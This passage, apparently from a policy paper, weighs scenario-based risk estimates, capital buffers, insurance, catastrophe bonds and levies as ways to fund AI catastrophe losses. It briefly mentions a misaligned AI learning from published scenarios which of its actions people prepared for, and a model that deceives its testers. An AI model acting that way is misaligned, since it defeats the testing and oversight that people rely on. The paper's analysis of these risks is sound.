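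Analysts who don't write scenarios will still think of some of the dangers. If they notice a share π of this risk, their error is (π − 1) × λ × ξ. At π = 0.25, they would underestimate the expected loss by $45 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues also want one group to write the scenarios and another to estimate their probabilities. A good writer can make almost any disaster seem likely, and an underwriter with no stake in the scenario is freer to assign it a probability close to zero.

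Carpenter and colleagues' proof that the exercise improves estimates assumes that underwriters' errors in the size of losses average out. The Bank of England's climate exercise gives reason to doubt this, because better modelling mostly raised the estimated losses. Underwriters of imaginary disasters never see an actual loss, so they would have little chance to discover a shared mistake. Published scenarios could also help terrorists, or teach a misaligned AI system which of its actions people were prepared for, so Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some of them secret.

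More seriously for slow-onset risks, the method leaves them out on purpose. The underlying model divides losses into a steady trend, small random movements and sudden jumps:

X(t) = αt + σw(t) − (Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N),

where α is the trend, σw(t) the random movement and each Z the loss from one of N catastrophes. The underwriters estimate only the catastrophes. They also treat each type as equally likely to happen at any time, so a growing hazard appears only when they repeat the exercise.

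An agency could adapt the method fairly easily. It could write a scenario in which an AI failure occurs in 2040, after hospitals have stopped training staff to work without AI, and ask for the probability of the same failure in 2027, 2033 and 2040. The differences would show how much the slow decline had added to the risk. The adapted method would still miss harm that never led to a sudden failure.

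The exercise does not set aside any reserves, but it could supply the probabilities that the other proposals lack. Those proposals differ in what they would hold in reserve and for how long.

| Proposal | Period it covers | What is in reserve | Basis for the amount | Who bears losses beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mehta's buffers | The last few weeks or quarters, plus new test results | Restrictions and extra testing, no money | Scores for the model's power, testing and behaviour | Victims and governments; no equivalent of a central bank's emergency lending |
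| Reserve linked to revenue | None stated | Up to 35% of revenue, or more | Capability and how far outsiders can verify the model | The developer's other assets, then victims |
| Compulsory insurance | Length of the policy, normally a year | Cover of $2 billion or more | Inspections and models of how accidents happen | The developer's other assets, then the government |
| Catastrophe bond | Length of the bond, often three years | Investors' money in a separate account | Investors' view of the specified event | The developer's other assets, then the government |
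| Dark speculation | Any period the agency chooses | Nothing | Underwriters' estimates for written scenarios | It pays no losses |

### A one-in-200 buffer for a developer

A government that wanted a capital rule for developers might well copy the European insurance standard, although none of these proposals uses it. Suppose a developer faces one possible loss of $30 billion, with a probability of 0.1% in the first year. If the probability doubles every five years, as in the earlier example, a 99.5% VaR requires no capital for the first twelve years.

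With AI the probability could rise much faster. If it doubles every year, the requirement is zero for three years and $30 billion in the fourth, when the annual probability reaches 0.8%. The developer would have to raise all of the money just as investors learned why it was needed. If the doubling continued, the chance of the loss occurring by the end of year 8 would be 23%. The Swiss measure, the average of the worst 1% of outcomes, would give more warning, rising from $3 billion in the first year to $6 billion, $12 billion and $24 billion in the next three. A three-year catastrophe bond would also reflect some of the growth from the start, because its investors would face an average annual probability of 0.23%, more than twice the first year's.

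The result would also depend on how many scenarios officials had written. The nerve-agent attack has a $30 billion loss and a 0.2% annual probability. If an independent scenario is added that is equally likely and costs $50 billion, the chance that either happens is about 0.4%, so the VaR is zero. If a third is added, costing $100 billion, the chance that at least one happens rises to about 0.6%, and the VaR becomes $30 billion. A developer's requirement could therefore go from zero to $30 billion because an official added a scenario, even though the developer's models had become no more dangerous.

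### Losses larger than the company

A better formula would not remove the more basic limit on how much money is available to pay for losses. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI catastrophe with only about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it caused a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover, as they did for terrorism after September 2001. A $2 billion policy would pay for 2% of the direct damage. The developer would owe the rest, but its shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth, which might be little after such a disaster.

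Compensation also can't undo some kinds of harm. It can pay for a new power station but can't bring back the dead, and if a catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to compensate. An insurance supervisor can accept a 1-in-200 chance that a firm fails in a given year because other insurers can take over its policies. Nobody could take over from humanity, so no amount of capital would make the same chance of extinction acceptable.

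The price of a catastrophe bond would not reflect the risk of human extinction. Investors want extra interest for disasters in which they would lose their money and still need it. If everyone dies, it makes no difference to them whether they held this bond or a safer one. A low yield could therefore mean either that investors think extinction is unlikely or that they have ignored it.

### Whether the incentives still work

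Supporters of insurance reasonably reply that a premium can change a developer's behaviour even if the policy could never cover the loss. Trout's earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), observes that the most successful developers may be the ones that most underestimate the danger, because more cautious competitors move slowly. An executive who is sure that nothing will go wrong has little reason to fear a future lawsuit, but must still pay a premium now. For an irreversible catastrophe, the only financial penalties that can work are those imposed beforehand.

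How well they work depends on the amounts. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $5 trillion of damage. A safety programme costing $1 billion a year would halve that probability and save society $2.5 billion a year on average, so it is worth having. But the owners can lose only their $500 billion, so the programme is worth $250 million a year to them, which is less than it costs.

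Suppose developers must also buy $2 billion of insurance at a 10% premium, or $200 million. If the insurer halves the premium for a developer that adopts the programme, the owners gain another $100 million. Their total benefit is then $350 million, which still gives them no financial reason to spend $1 billion. If the discount reflected only the fall in expected claims from this catastrophe, it would be $1 million.

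The insurer could refuse to cover a developer without the programme, which would be a powerful threat under a mandate. But the insurer would lose at most $2 billion, whether the disaster did $2 billion of damage or destroyed civilisation, so it has no financial reason to demand expensive precautions that prevent only the very worst outcomes. Trout expects that, above some level of damage, a higher limit would make little difference to how much developers and insurers spend on safety. This is plausible for measures that reduce both small and large losses, such as protecting a model from theft, but less so for measures against dangers that arise only in the most capable systems, such as a model that deceives its testers.

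The argument about optimistic executives still holds with these figures. An executive who thinks the chance of catastrophe is one in a million would put the company's expected loss at $500,000 a year, so a premium of $200 million is a much stronger signal. But if the insurer can't tell a careful developer from a careless one, both pay that premium. Trout accepts that insurers may have to rely on rough indicators such as the size of a developer's business, but thinks premiums set this way could still discourage companies from deploying AI too widely or too quickly. The effect would probably be small, because $200 million is only 0.5% of $40 billion in revenue.

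A reserve linked to revenue could give a stronger incentive, since moving down a tier would save a developer $480 million a year, nearly five times the insurance discount. But it would reward whatever the tiers measured, and a developer might pass the required audit without becoming much safer. Mehta's restrictions are better suited than the reserve or the insurance discount to catastrophes that money can't repair. They can stop a model from reaching other systems while people find out whether it is safe, and they don't depend on anyone being able to pay afterwards.

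### Harm without a claimant

The case for insurance is weakest for slow, diffuse harm. Insurers set premiums by the claims they expect, and they expect none if victims can't show who harmed them. Trout gives the example of the disappearance of local newsrooms in the United States. Online advertising, social media algorithms and changing business models all contributed, and many readers hardly noticed the loss. Nobody could say which company should pay whom. He concludes that diffuse harms, and those that take a long time to appear, are always hard to regulate through insurance.

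Harm from asbestos was easier to turn into a legal claim. A worker with mesothelioma had a recognised disease and could often name an employer, and courts could find an old insurance policy to pay the claim. Citizens who wait longer for benefits because an agency can no longer work without AI have no comparable case, since the supplier's system did what the agency bought it to do and the agency chose to let its staff go. For an insurer, the fair premium for that harm is zero, so it won't send anyone to inspect the agency.

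A levy can be collected even when no one makes a claim. The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund in the United States, for example, gets most of its income from a fixed tax on each barrel of oil. Trout considers such funds the worst form of insurance for preventing accidents, because careful and careless companies pay the same rate, and he would accept one only alongside strict regulation. A levy for lost skills, however, could fund prevention. The benefits agency needed 12 million a year to keep 200 more trained officials. If it paid its AI supplier 60 million a year, a 20% levy on the contract would cover this.

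The government could return the levy to any agency that got through a trial week without AI. Only agencies that had lost their skills would then pay, and they would be paying to rebuild them. The government would still have to choose the rate and the pass mark without knowing how likely an agency was ever to need those officials.
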